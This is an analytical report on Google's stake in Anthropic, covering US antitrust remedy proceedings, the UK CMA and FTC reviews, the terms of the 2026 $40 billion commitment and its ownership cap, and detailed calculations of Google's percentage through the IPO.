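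The size of the stake makes part of this argument plausible. At the March 2025 valuation, Google's 14% was worth about $8.6 billion, roughly two and a half times what Anthropic raised from all investors in that month's funding round. Investors who bought the stake would have paid Google and might have had less to put into Anthropic itself. The problem would have remained as Anthropic grew, since Google's stake in February 2026 was probably still worth more than the $30 billion that Anthropic raised that month. But investors' demand for Anthropic stock turned out to be very strong, so it is harder to say how much damage a sale would have done.

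The government did not object to Anthropic's friend-of-the-court brief, but it opposed the written testimony from co-founder Tom Brown. According to MediaPost, the government argued that it had too little time before the April hearing to question Brown and obtain more documents from Anthropic.

The government dropped its demand for a forced sale in March and then called the request for testimony moot, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Anthropic View Of Google Search Fix Is Now Moot*. Anthropic still wanted to take part because the government was now asking for notice of future investments. Mehta turned the company down in early April (Perlman, 2025, *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix*). Anthropic's account of the harm therefore remained its lawyers' argument, and the government never got to test it by questioning Brown.

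### From a sale to a notice

In its revised proposal, filed on March 7, 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice said evidence gathered for the hearing indicated that banning Google's AI investments "could cause unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The department's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) does not specify those consequences. The department still worried that Google could use its wealth to gain influence over AI developers, so it asked for advance notice of new deals.

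Donald Trump had succeeded Joe Biden as president in January. The law firm Mintz's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments* (2025) called the revision the first concrete sign that the two administrations differed on how closely to scrutinize AI. But the new administration still asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

Four days after the revision, in which the government stopped asking for a sale, the *New York Times* reported that Google owned 14% of Anthropic. Until then, the public had not known how much Google might have had to sell.

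Anthropic also opposed the notice requirement. In a joint brief filed on May 9, 2025, Anthropic and two technology industry groups, Engine Advocacy and TechNet, argued that the proposal "would harm, not benefit, AI competition". In a passage quoted by Godoy of Reuters, they wrote that without Google's investments in companies like Anthropic, only the largest technology companies would lead in AI. TechNet added that the wording was so broad that it could restrict Google from taking part in TechNet's own advocacy.

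### What the judge decided

Mehta rejected the notice requirement on September 2, 2025. It would have applied whenever Google planned to buy "any interest in, or part of," a company that competes with it in search or controls a generative AI product, or to form or expand a partnership with one. Google would have had to wait 30 days after giving the government all the information requested.

His reason, which ITIF had already given against the forced sale, was that a remedy has to fit the violation, and the violation "involved no anticompetitive acquisition or joint venture by Google". He cited the antitrust case against Microsoft two decades earlier, in which another judge had refused a similar but broader requirement for the same reason.

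Mehta never ruled on a forced sale because the government had withdrawn its request for one. The request would probably have failed, because if a duty to report investments had too little to do with the violation, a duty to sell them would have been even harder to justify. Mehta also refused to order the sale of Chrome, finding that Google had not used it to impose any illegal restraints.

The opinion does restrict Google's AI business in other ways. It bars exclusive contracts for distributing the Gemini app and requires Google to share some search data with qualified competitors.

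Mehta found the generative AI market "highly competitive", with many new entrants and plenty of capital. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the US market in December 2024, Gemini 7% and Claude 3%. This is one competitor's estimate, and it does not seem to reflect Anthropic's large business with companies and software developers. Mehta mentioned Google's investment in one sentence of his description of Anthropic and did not assess its effect on competition.

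The court issued its final judgment on December 5, 2025, according to a brief by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), and both sides appealed. The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument when supporters of the government filed the *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026) in August 2026. According to PPC Land, a bipartisan brief calling for a tougher remedy argued that Google had used its search monopoly to extend into AI markets, and that the remedy should account for this. The appeal could therefore still change how the judgment treats AI. A forced sale of the Anthropic stake is unlikely, since the government was no longer asking for one when the hearing began.

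### Why the UK had no power to act

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reached its decision on November 19, 2024, the day before the US government proposed the forced sale. It did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition, because it found that the partnership was not a merger under UK law. A "relevant merger situation" has to meet these conditions:

- Two businesses have ceased to be distinct, meaning that they have come under common ownership or control.
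- The target's UK turnover exceeds a threshold, then £70 million, or the deal meets a separate test based on the companies' share of supply.
- If the deal is already complete, the CMA refers it for an in-depth investigation within four months of the deal or of the material facts emerging, whichever is later.

A company can have control with far less than a majority of the votes. The lowest level of control that counts is "material influence", which the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes as the ability to influence the target's commercial policy, including its strategic direction. This influence can come from votes or board seats, or from a supply contract or loan that the target depends on so heavily that it has to consider the other company's wishes.

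Google had no votes and no right to appoint directors, and its convertible notes could convert only into more non-voting shares. But a side letter allowed it to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, rights that did not appear in the *Times*' summary of the US court papers. The companies signed the first version of the letter in October 2022, several months before the press reported Google's first investment. The CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, during a separate inquiry into Amazon's investment in Anthropic.

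The CMA accepted that consultation rights could contribute to influence but decided that they were not enough, partly because other investors, whose interests might differ from Google's, had the same or similar rights. It also found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google when setting its commercial policy. The companies' internal documents showed a lot of contact between them, but most of it was technical and concerned the computing and distribution agreements.

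The CMA found that Anthropic had arranged its supplies to avoid relying on a single company. Amazon was its primary cloud provider in 2023, it sold its models through several channels, and it kept raising money from a range of investors. None of the agreements required Google's consent to a particular course of action.

Anthropic's UK turnover was also below £70 million. The CMA did not need to decide whether the partnership met the share-of-supply test, because it had already found no material influence.

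The CMA had access to contracts and internal documents that outsiders have not seen, so its decision is better evidence than either company's public statements. But readers cannot check all of its reasoning because, at the companies' request, it removed confidential details from the published text. These include Google's percentage of the fully diluted shares in August 2024 and some of the rights in the side letter.

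The CMA's conclusion also covers only the partnership "in its current form". The finding on voting rights would probably be similar today, since Google's shares still generally carry none. The finding on dependence is less certain now that Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion for computing. Anthropic has grown so much that low UK turnover would probably no longer keep a deal outside the CMA's powers.

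### The FTC's study

The FTC examined the partnership through a market study, which does not allow it to order a company to sell anything. Its January 2025 staff report covered Google's and Amazon's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI, which together involved more than $20 billion of investment. The FTC noted that all three cloud companies also develop their own AI models.

The staff found that the partnerships gave the cloud companies "consultation, control, and exclusivity rights" to varying degrees (quoted in *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships*, 2025). That phrase describes all three partnerships together, so it does not show that Google had every kind of right. The CMA had found that Google's computing and distribution agreements with Anthropic were non-exclusive.

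The FTC staff also reported that the cloud companies could obtain sensitive technical and business information that might be unavailable to others. This concern applies more directly to Google and Anthropic, because a chip supplier may learn how much computing its customer needs and when, and Google could use that knowledge in planning Gemini. The staff raised this access as a possible harm and did not accuse either company of misusing information.

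Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said that such partnerships could "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of key AI inputs. But the Lexington Institute argued in *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* that the report contained no disturbing findings. Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman a few days later, dissented in part (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). In August 2025 the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke still considered the report's significance under the new administration uncertain (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

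### Is a non-voting stake harmless?

The best argument that Google's stake doesn't harm competition is that Google has no votes it could use to direct Anthropic, and that Amazon, another large investor, has different interests. Google's money may even have increased competition by helping Anthropic develop models that rival Gemini.

However, owning shares in a rival can weaken a company's reasons to compete with it, even if the shares carry no votes. Suppose a customer switches from Gemini to Claude, which costs Google $100 of profit and earns Anthropic $100. Google's 13.4% stake gives it an economic interest in $13.40 of Anthropic's gain, which reduces its net loss to $86.60 and gives it slightly less reason to compete for the customer. Google also earns money when Anthropic buys more computing from Google to serve that customer, which reduces the loss further.

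This effect is small and applies to Google. The Justice Department also worried that Anthropic would compete less hard, but Google's shares alone do not explain why it would. Anthropic gets no part of Gemini's profits, so it would have to fear losing something Google provides, such as money or chips.

Mehta's findings on capital weaken both sides' arguments. If capital for AI companies is plentiful, Google can't easily control Anthropic by threatening to stop investing, but Anthropic's argument that competition in AI depends on Google's investments is also less convincing. Chips are harder to replace than money at short notice, and the contracts for them would remain in force if Google sold every share. A forced sale would end Google's interest in Anthropic's profits, and perhaps its consultation rights, but it would do much less to reduce Anthropic's dependence on Google or Google's access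 to sensitive information.

### Did anyone review the 2026 purchases?

It is unclear whether any competition authority reviewed Google's April 2026 commitment or the shares it bought alongside the IPO. The UK decision, the FTC study and Mehta's opinion all came earlier. US authorities keep merger filings confidential, so a review could have taken place without a public announcement.

The main US notice law, the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act, requires companies to report large acquisitions and wait before completing them. The minimum size for a reportable deal was $126.4 million in 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, and Google's $10 billion purchase in April was far larger. But the act applies to voting securities and assets, and buyers of non-voting stock or ordinary debt generally do not have to file. Google may therefore not have had to report either purchase.

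The requirement that Mehta rejected would have closed this gap, because it covered "any interest" in a company with a generative AI product. Google would have had to report the April purchase and wait at least 30 days. Bloomberg reported that Google would instead pay the $10 billion immediately.

The US government can challenge a purchase even if the buyer did not have to report it. The Clayton Act prohibits buying any part of another company's stock if doing so may substantially lessen competition. It exempts stock bought solely as an investment and not used to reduce competition, and Google would probably invoke that exemption. The government would need evidence of harm from the stake itself, which neither the search case nor the FTC study produced.

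In the UK, the CMA's four-month limit probably runs until about March 2027 for the shares Google bought in November 2026. For the April purchase, the limit expired in August if the material facts were public from the start, but runs until late February 2027 if they emerged only with the S-1 on October 26. For either purchase, the CMA would first have to find that Google had gained material influence over Anthropic.

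## What did Google commit in April 2026?

In April 2026 Google committed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic. It paid $10 billion for non-voting preferred stock, and Anthropic could request up to $30 billion more if it met revenue targets and certain conditions in its computing contracts. By late November 2026 Google had probably paid $30 billion of the total, leaving about $10 billion that Anthropic can still request. The price at which that money would turn into shares is not public.

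### The announcement

Anthropic announced the commitment on April 24, 2026. According to Bloomberg, Google would invest $10 billion in cash at a valuation of $350 billion, and another $30 billion if Anthropic hit performance targets. Google would also support a large expansion of Anthropic's computing capacity (five gigawatts, according to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet*).

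Amazon had announced a similar deal earlier that week, to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later. Most of the announced total in both deals was conditional.

Google and Anthropic had already signed their agreement in March, according to Zinner. The public learned about it several weeks later and learned most of its terms only when Anthropic filed its S-1 in October.

### Was the valuation $350 billion or $380 billion?

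Anthropic raised $30 billion in its Series G round of February 2026, at a pre-money valuation of $350 billion and a post-money valuation of $380 billion. Anthropic used the pre-money valuation for Google's purchase. Other accounts from that spring, including Gruber's estimate of Google's stake in May, used the post-money valuation for the company as a whole.

The two valuations describe the same share price, which was $259.14 on Forge's figures. At that price, $10 billion buys about 38.6 million shares. To find what part of the company this was, the right starting point is $380 billion, because the shares that Anthropic sold in February already existed when Google bought its own:

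10 ÷ (380 + 10) = 2.6%

Starting from a valuation of $350 billion gives a stake of 2.8%. That figure would be correct only if Google had paid about 8% less per share than the February investors. The stock's name, Series G-2, suggests it was a second batch of the February round, sold at the same price. Amazon bought about $5 billion of the same stock under its own agreement.

The March signing also helps explain why Google paid the price set in February's funding round, which was only weeks old when the companies agreed on terms. By the end of May, other investors were buying at a pre-money valuation of $900 billion.

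### What the contract requires

Google bought non-voting preferred stock with the first $10 billion. Lichtenberg reported that all of Google's stake was Class N stock at the IPO, so the preferred shares had become Class N by then.

The rest of the money is in the Google financing facility, which Anthropic can draw on until December 2030. Under the contract, Anthropic has to ask for the money and may choose not to, so $40 billion is the maximum. The April reports implied that Google would pay automatically once Anthropic met its targets.

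The targets are for trailing twelve-month revenue, which is what Anthropic actually earned over the previous twelve months. AI companies usually announce a "run-rate" instead, which scales up revenue from a recent period, often a month, to a full year. Anthropic said that its run-rate had passed $47 billion in May 2026. Its actual revenue for the first six months of the year was $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Since the company was growing quickly, it almost certainly earned less in the previous six months, so its trailing revenue at the end of June was almost certainly below $33 billion. A trailing-revenue target is therefore harder to reach early than a run-rate target, and one very good month has little effect on trailing revenue.

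Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets. If so, the revenue condition had not yet kept it from receiving any of the money, though later targets may be higher. Anthropic's November 2 filing reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). Revenue was therefore higher in the third quarter than in the entire first half.

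Access to the money also depends on conditions under "certain third-party compute agreements". Zinner does not name the third parties, but the chip company Broadcom is an obvious candidate. Axios reported that Google's April commitment expanded an existing arrangement between Anthropic, Broadcom and Google. According to Rijo, Broadcom agreed on March 31 to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash rent for chips. Google may have wanted assurance that the computing capacity would be built before it paid for more stock.

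Amazon's facility becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under its commercial agreements with Amazon, whereas Google's money depends largely on how much Anthropic sells.

Google can defer the money tied to a revenue target even if Anthropic meets the target. This makes the facility less useful in an emergency, because Anthropic can't be sure when the cash will arrive. Zinner does not say how long the delay can last.

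### What Anthropic blacked out

Anthropic redacted parts of the contracts attached to the S-1, including the revenue targets tied to Google's money, the units of capacity tied to Amazon's money, and the prices of chip systems. SEC rules allow a company to redact information that it treats as private or confidential and that is not material, meaning not important to an investor's decision.

Outsiders therefore can't check how demanding the targets are. They could be so low that Anthropic was always going to meet them, or they could rise steeply toward 2030. Anthropic says that it has exceeded them so far and that the numbers are immaterial, which suggests it did not expect them to be a serious obstacle. But Anthropic wrote the S-1 to sell shares, and its statement about exceeding the targets covers only the past.

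### Why did $30 billion become $20 billion?

In April, Anthropic announced $30 billion of conditional funding from Google. Its October S-1 described up to $20 billion of further financing, none of which Anthropic had drawn by June 30. The $10 billion difference most likely arose because Google invested that amount in Anthropic's Series H round in May, reducing the financing still available.

Amazon similarly reported that its $5 billion investment in the Series H left $15 billion of its $20 billion facility available, according to EconoTimes. An investor could therefore use up part of its facility by buying stock in a funding round, without Anthropic drawing on it.

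The contract and Google's total spending point the same way. Rijo, who described the contracts attached to the S-1, put the money that Google can tie to revenue targets at $30 billion. If that is the amount in the original contract, something had reduced it to $20 billion by the time Anthropic wrote its prospectus. And Google had invested about $23 billion before the IPO, on Lichtenberg's figures. The press reports from 2023 to early 2025 add up to between $3.3 billion and $3.55 billion, so with $10 billion of Series G-2 stock and another $10 billion in May, the total would be

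3.3 to 3.55 + 10 + 10 = $23.3 billion to $23.55 billion

This nearly matches. It is also slight evidence against Google having paid the $750 million note due in September 2025, which would have brought the total to just over $24 billion. The difference is small enough to come from rounding or errors in the early press reports.

The May purchase remains an inference, since Zinner's description of Google's agreement does not mention it. The March agreement also gave Google the right to buy $10 billion of stock at the IPO. According to EconoTimes, any purchase under that right would reduce the $20 billion facility by the same amount, so the two can't be added together to explain the announced $30 billion.

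For the same reason, the stock that Google bought alongside the IPO was part of the $40 billion commitment and did not come on top of it. Google's choice to buy about $10 billion of stock in November should have left the facility at about $10 billion:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Paid by Google | Left of the $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to April | Purchase of Series G-2 stock | $10 billion | $30 billion |
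| May | Purchase in the Series H (inferred) | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| June 30 | No draws so far | None | $20 billion |
| November 20 | Private sale alongside the IPO closes | About $10 billion | About $10 billion |

Google decided whether to use its right to buy at the IPO, while only Anthropic can request money from the facility. By buying in November, Google chose when to invest $10 billion that Anthropic might otherwise have requested later or never.

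### How the ownership cap works

Money that would take Google above its 14.99% cap stays in interest-free notes unless Google waives the cap. In practice, the process should work like this:

1. Anthropic draws on the facility, or Google buys stock, and the companies calculate how many shares the money would buy.
2. They add those shares to the ones Google already owns and work out its new percentage.
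3. If the result is 14.99% or less, Google receives all the shares.
4. If the result is higher, Google can waive the cap and still receive all of them. Otherwise it receives shares up to the cap, and the rest of its money becomes or remains a note.
5. The note can convert later if Google's percentage has fallen far enough. This last step is an inference from Amazon's notes, which can convert whenever its own cap leaves room.

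Suppose Anthropic had 1,000 shares, Google owned 145 of them, and Google paid for 10 new ones. Receiving all 10 would give Google 155 out of 1,010, or 15.3%. With 5 new shares it would own 150 out of 1,005, or 14.9%, and a sixth would put it just over the cap. Google would therefore receive 5 shares and hold a note for the other half of its money. If Anthropic then sold 100 shares to other investors, Google's stake would fall to 13.6%. The note could then convert into the remaining 5 shares, which would raise Google's stake to only 14.0%.

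The private sale alongside the IPO had its own version of this rule, with a last step, the "rollover note", that Google apparently did not need. EconoTimes reported that $10 billion would buy about 135 million shares at the assumed price of $74. At the actual price of $83, it bought about 120 million, and Google ended up with 13.4% of the outstanding shares.

The 15% cap mainly protects Google. Anthropic decides when to draw on the facility, so without the cap Google's stake could rise above 15% when Google didn't want it to, for instance during an antitrust case. The cap does little to protect Anthropic from Google owning too much, because Google can waive it. Amazon can also waive its 12% cap, but chose not to for the IPO.

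Google gives up interest in exchange for this flexibility, so its return depends on the shares it eventually receives. Broadcom's notes pay 9% a year, or 13% if they are issued during a breach of the agreement.

### What counts toward the cap?

Shares that Google owns count toward the cap, but its unconverted notes evidently do not, since otherwise moving money into a note would not keep Google below the limit. It is less clear what total the 14.99% is a percentage of, and Zinner does not specify it.

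Amazon's position offers a clue. Its notes can convert only while its stake is at or below 12%, according to Lichtenberg, and yet it owned 14.6% of the outstanding shares after the IPO. The cap must therefore use a larger total than the outstanding shares, or leave out some of the shares Amazon owns. If Amazon had converted as many notes as its cap allowed, its 1.94 billion shares would be 12% of

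1.94 billion ÷ 0.12 = 16.2 billion shares

Only about 13.2 billion shares were outstanding, but the fully diluted total was larger. *Fortune* valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion at the IPO price, which implies about 18 billion shares after the offering and just under 17 billion before it. The pre-offering figure is close to 16.2 billion, so the cap probably refers to fully diluted shares. The British competition authority also used the fully diluted total to describe Google's holding in 2024. However, Amazon's cap may cover only shares from notes and exclude the stock it bought for cash.

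If Google's cap is also based on fully diluted shares, Google's stake was about 10% (1.77 billion of 18 billion shares) rather than 13.4%, which put it much further below the cap. To reach the cap, Google would then need far more stock than it could buy with the remaining facility, unless the price was very low.

### At what price does the remaining money convert?

The price is public for only part of Google's commitment. Google bought the Series G-2 stock at a price based on the $350 billion valuation, and the March agreement set its later purchase at the IPO price. Anthropic confirmed that all seven buyers in the private sale paid $83 a share. If Google took part in the Series H, it presumably paid the same as the other investors in that round.

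No conversion price for the remaining $10 billion is public. Rijo found several conversion prices blacked out by Anthropic but did not specify whether Google's was one of them. The contract could fix a price in advance or use the market price when Anthropic draws the money.

The difference would be large. Anthropic appears to have split each share into ten before the IPO, so February's $259.14 corresponds to $25.91 in current shares. The table compares that price with the IPO price, starting from Google's 1.77 billion shares and 13.2 billion outstanding:

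| Conversion price | Shares for $10 billion | Google's stake in the outstanding shares |
|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (IPO price) | 120 million | 14.2% |
| $25.91 (February price) | 386 million | 15.9%, unless the cap applies |

If the cap uses fully diluted shares, Google would stay below 14.99% at both the IPO price and the February price. If it uses outstanding shares, Google would stay below the cap at the IPO price but exceed it at the February price, and would then have to waive the cap or leave roughly $3.6 billion in a note.

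A price linked to the market is more likely, because Anthropic decides whether to draw the money. At $25.91 a share, Anthropic would give Google 386 million shares for $10 billion, when those shares were worth about $32 billion at the IPO price. Anthropic would do better to sell new stock to the public, so the facility would be almost worthless to it. Google also paid the current price in November. But Amazon's old notes have fixed conversion prices far below the market, so Anthropic has accepted such terms before, though it was much smaller then and had fewer ways to raise money.

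Anthropic may not need the remaining money soon. It received about $117.6 billion, before fees, from the IPO and the private sale. But according to EconoTimes, its November 2 filing listed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, including $213.8 billion that it could cancel or would owe only if related agreements met certain conditions. Google's $10 billion would cover about 1% of the $895.4 billion.

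## How did the new money change Google's percentage?

Google invested about $30 billion in Anthropic between April and November 2026, and held 13.4% of the outstanding shares after the IPO, slightly less than the 14% it owned in March 2025. If Google had bought nothing in 2026, its stake would have been between 8% and 9%, so most of the money offset dilution.

Maintaining its percentage was expensive for Google because Anthropic's valuation rose quickly. One percent of the company cost $615 million in March 2025, nearly $4 billion at the price Google paid in April 2026, $9.65 billion in May and about $15 billion at the IPO.

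Share counts below are adjusted for Anthropic's apparent ten-for-one split, which reduces the $259.14 per share that Google paid in April to $25.91.

### What each purchase bought

At $25.91, Google's first $10 billion bought about 386 million current shares. Measured against the $350 billion valuation plus February's $30 billion, Amazon's $5 billion purchase of the same stock in April and Google's own money, the purchase was

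10 ÷ (350 + 30 + 5 + 10) = 2.5%

of the company. Google's stake rose by less than 2.5 percentage points, because newly issued shares also dilute the ones their buyer already has. If Google held 12% in February, for example, it would have held 14.1% after both purchases.

Google apparently bought another $10 billion of stock in May, in the Series H round. Anthropic (2026) announced that the $65 billion round included $15 billion already committed by hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies). Of this, $5 billion came from Amazon, but Anthropic did not name the source of the other $10 billion. Microsoft could have supplied some of it, but its whole commitment was at most $5 billion, and it had already taken part in the February round. Google's conditional funding also shrank by exactly $10 billion at about that time. However, Forge lists Amazon but not Google among the main Series H investors,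 though its lists are incomplete.

At the Series H price of $58.90 per current share, Google's $10 billion bought about 170 million shares, or 1.0% of a company valued at $965 billion. The same amount had bought more than twice as many shares in April.

Google made its third purchase alongside the IPO. Anthropic (2026) priced the offering at $83 a share on November 18. Google's $10 billion, part of the $26 billion private sale, bought about 120 million shares at that price, or 0.9% of the shares outstanding afterward.

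| Purchase | Price per current share | Shares | Stake bought, fully diluted at the time | Percentage of outstanding shares after the IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | $25.91 | 386 million | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| May (inferred) | $58.90 | 170 million | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| November | $83.00 | 120 million | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| All three | $44.37 on average | 676 million | | 5.1% |

The last column shows the combined effect of the three purchases, because it measures them all against the same total. More than half of the shares came from the April purchase.

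Google's percentage fell despite its November purchase. Just before the new shares were issued, and counting the notes Amazon converted for the listing, Google owned about 13.8% of the outstanding stock. Its stake would have dropped to 12.6% if it had not taken part in the private sale. Google would have needed to spend about $15 billion at the IPO price, instead of $10 billion, to stay at 13.8%.

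### From 13.7% to 13.4%

On November 17, Anthropic projected that Google would own 13.7%, assuming a price of $74 a share and a purchase of about 135 million shares. Lichtenberg reported that the final prospectus listed Google's stake as 13.4%, or 1.77 billion shares.

Two changes explain the difference. Because the price was higher, Google received about 15 million fewer shares for its $10 billion. Anthropic also enlarged the public offering from 825 million to 980 million shares, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). The additional 155 million shares were all newly issued, and they account for about two-thirds of the fall.

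It is possible to check the 13.4% against an earlier filing. Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, reported that on November 10 Anthropic expected about 13.09 billion shares to be outstanding after the offering and the private sale. The larger offering added 155 million. At $83 instead of $74, the seven companies in the private sale received about 38 million fewer shares for their $26 billion. If the November 10 figure already included the whole private sale, the new total was

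13.09 + 0.155 − 0.038 = 13.21 billion

and Google's 1.77 billion shares were 13.4% of it.

The prospectus percentage leaves out the underwriters' 147 million extra shares. With them included, the total was about 13.35 billion shares, Google's stake was about 13.3%, and Amazon's fell from 14.6% to about 14.5%.

### 13.4% of what?

At $83 each, 13.2 billion outstanding shares are worth about $1.1 trillion. But Oreskovic reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion at the same price, which implies about 18 billion shares. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported two valuations from the first day of trading that also imply about 18 billion shares: $2.01 trillion at the opening price of $111.50 and $1.75 trillion at the closing price of $97.17.

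The larger number is the fully diluted total, which gives Google a stake of

1.77 ÷ 18.0 = 9.8%

The May valuation leads to nearly the same total. Dividing $965 billion by $58.90 gives 16.4 billion fully diluted shares. Anthropic then issued 1.1 billion in the IPO and 313 million in the private sale, for a total of 17.8 billion. New staff awards since May or rounding in the reported valuations could account for the 200 million difference.

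Google owns 13.4% of the stock that exists now, and that share would determine its portion of any dividend Anthropic paid today. Once staff and lenders have received their shares, Google's current holding will amount to something closer to 9.8%. The actual figure may be slightly higher, because some employees will leave before they have earned all their shares, but future share issues would lower it.

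Multiplying 13.4% by $1.5 trillion overstates the value of Google's shares by more than a third, because the percentage is calculated without the unissued shares and the valuation includes them.

### What if Google had bought nothing in 2026?

Subtracting the three purchases from Google's 1.77 billion shares leaves about 1.09 billion that it must have acquired earlier. What percentage these would have been after the IPO depends on what Anthropic would have done without Google's money:

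- If other investors had bought the same shares at the same prices, Google would have owned 1.09 of 13.21 billion shares, or 8.3%.
- If Anthropic had simply sold fewer shares, Google would have owned 1.09 of 12.53 billion, or 8.7%.

The first case is more realistic for the later purchases, as Anthropic had little trouble finding buyers in May and November.

An estimate that does not use Google's share count gives a similar result. Based on the dilution since March 2025, Google held an estimated 10% to 12% of Anthropic in February 2026. The stock Anthropic sold in April, May and November would have reduced that by about a sixth, to between 8% and 10%.

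The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that Google bought shares in the Series H in May. If it did not, it must have owned about 1.26 billion shares before April, and its stake without the 2026 purchases would have been a little under 10%. But that would make it hard to explain Lichtenberg's report that Google had invested $23 billion before the IPO.

### What the old shares reveal about the 14%

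Google's 14% stake in March 2025 was a percentage of outstanding shares, or of some other total smaller than the fully diluted count, unless Google sold a large block of stock before the IPO. Anthropic had about 11 billion fully diluted shares in March 2025, counted in current shares, and 14% of them would have been 1.54 billion. Adding only the April and November purchases would bring Google to more than 2 billion shares after the IPO, but it owned 1.77 billion.

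This makes it less likely that Google's early notes converted at the low price of $20.93, or $2.09 per current share. That price had seemed plausible because it put Google's estimated holding at about 14% of the fully diluted total. Google's actual holding was probably closer to 10%.

The table shows Google's fully diluted stake from March 2025. The totals through May 2026 are calculated from Forge's prices, and Google's shares are calculated backward from 1.77 billion.

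| Date | Google's shares | Fully diluted shares | Google's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1.09 billion | 11.0 billion | 10.0% |
| February 2026 | 1.09 billion | 14.7 billion | 7.5% |
| April 2026 | 1.48 billion | 15.2 billion | 9.7% |
| May 2026 | 1.65 billion | 16.4 billion | 10.1% |
| November 2026 | 1.77 billion | 18.0 billion | 9.8% |

The March 2025 row assumes that Google received no shares between then and April 2026. If Google paid the $750 million note due in September 2025, and the note converted into shares before April 2026, Google held less in March 2025 than the row shows.

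On this measure, Google's percentage fell by a quarter in less than a year, and Google regained almost all of that loss in the spring of 2026. It did so by buying about a fifth of all the shares added to the fully diluted total between February and November, a proportion roughly twice its own percentage stake. Most of the recovery came in April, when Google was still paying the February price.

Google's percentage of the outstanding shares in February is less certain. Subtracting the shares that Anthropic sold to investors for cash after February leaves about 10.3 billion outstanding, and Google's 1.09 billion were about 10.5% of those. But the 10.3 billion includes 1.6 billion current shares that Forge lists in the May round at the old prices of $20.93 and $50.48. These shares look like converted notes. If none of the notes had converted by February, about 8.7 billion shares were outstanding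 and Google owned about 12.5%. The range of 10.5% to 12.5% is close to the earlier estimate of 10% to 12%.

### Could $40 billion have taken Google to 23%?

At the April price, the whole $40 billion commitment would have bought

40 ÷ (350 + 30 + 5 + 40) = 9.4%

of Anthropic. Adding this to the 14% reported in 2025 gives 23.4%, but Google was never going to own that much under the terms of the agreement.

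Most of the money bought shares at more than the April price of $25.91. The first $30 billion would have bought about 1.16 billion shares at that price, but Google received 676 million because it paid more in May and November. If Anthropic draws the remaining $10 billion and it converts at $83 a share, the entire commitment will have bought about 800 million shares, roughly half as many as it would have at the April price.

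Simple addition would also be wrong if Google had paid the April price throughout. The 14% was out of date by then, and Google's new shares would have diluted its old ones. Starting from 12% in February, Google would have reached about 20%:

(12% × 380 + 40) ÷ 425 = 20.1%

Google would have reached the 14.99% ownership cap after converting only about $14 billion of the $40 billion into shares. The other $26 billion would have stayed in notes unless the cap was waived. If the cap applies to fully diluted shares, Google started from 7.5% and could have converted about $34 billion before reaching it.

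### Is Amazon's stake really only slightly larger?

Amazon holds 14.6% and Google 13.4%, but converting the rest of Amazon's notes would raise its stake to 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6%. The filings don't show Google holding a comparable amount of old notes.

On a fully diluted basis, Amazon holds about 19% of Anthropic, nearly twice Google's 9.8%. The fully diluted total of 18 billion shares evidently includes Amazon's unconverted notes. Between February and May that total grew by about 1.7 billion current shares, and new money accounts for almost 1.6 billion of that. The notes converted in the May round therefore added little, so Anthropic must have been counting them before they converted.

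The difference comes from the prices the two companies paid per share. Amazon's remaining notes can become 1.54 billion shares, and Amazon lent at most $6.2 billion for them, based on the balance Zinner found in the S-1. Google spent almost five times as much in 2026 for fewer than half as many shares.

Google's early investments were also cheap. If it had spent between $3.3 billion and $3.55 billion by early 2025, its 1.09 billion older shares cost about $3 each. Amazon's whole position, including the notes, cost an average of about $5 a share. Google's 2026 purchases, at an average of $44 a share, raised its overall average to about $19. Amazon invested another $10 billion in 2026, but the higher prices raised its average much less because it had so many shares from its notes.

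Amazon's notes will also lower Google's percentage when they convert. If Amazon converted all of them now, the outstanding total would rise to about 14.9 billion shares and Google's stake would fall from 13.3% to 11.9%, although Google would own the same number of shares. The two companies together would own about 35% of Anthropic, up from 28%. Amazon's own 12% cap delays conversion, but Amazon can waive it.

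### What would the remaining $10 billion add?

Zinner confirmed that $10 billion of the Google financing facility remained after the November purchase. If Anthropic drew all of it and the money converted at the IPO price, Google's stake, counting the underwriters' extra shares, would be

(1.77 + 0.12) ÷ (13.35 + 0.12) = 14.0%

Google's stake would rise by about 0.8 percentage points from the current 13.3%. On a fully diluted basis, it would rise from 9.8% to 10.4%.

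The new money would change Google's percentage less if the undisclosed conversion price rises with the market. If that price were twice the IPO price, Google would receive 60 million shares and own 13.6% of the outstanding stock.

The remaining $10 billion is not enough to bring Google to its cap at the IPO price. Reaching 14.99% of the outstanding shares would take about 273 million more shares and cost $22.6 billion. If the cap is based on the fully diluted total, Google would need to spend roughly $90 billion. The $10 billion would also not offset the dilution from Amazon's notes. If Amazon converted them all and Anthropic drew the whole facility at $83 a share, Google would own 12.6%.

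## Does the stake give Google influence over Anthropic?

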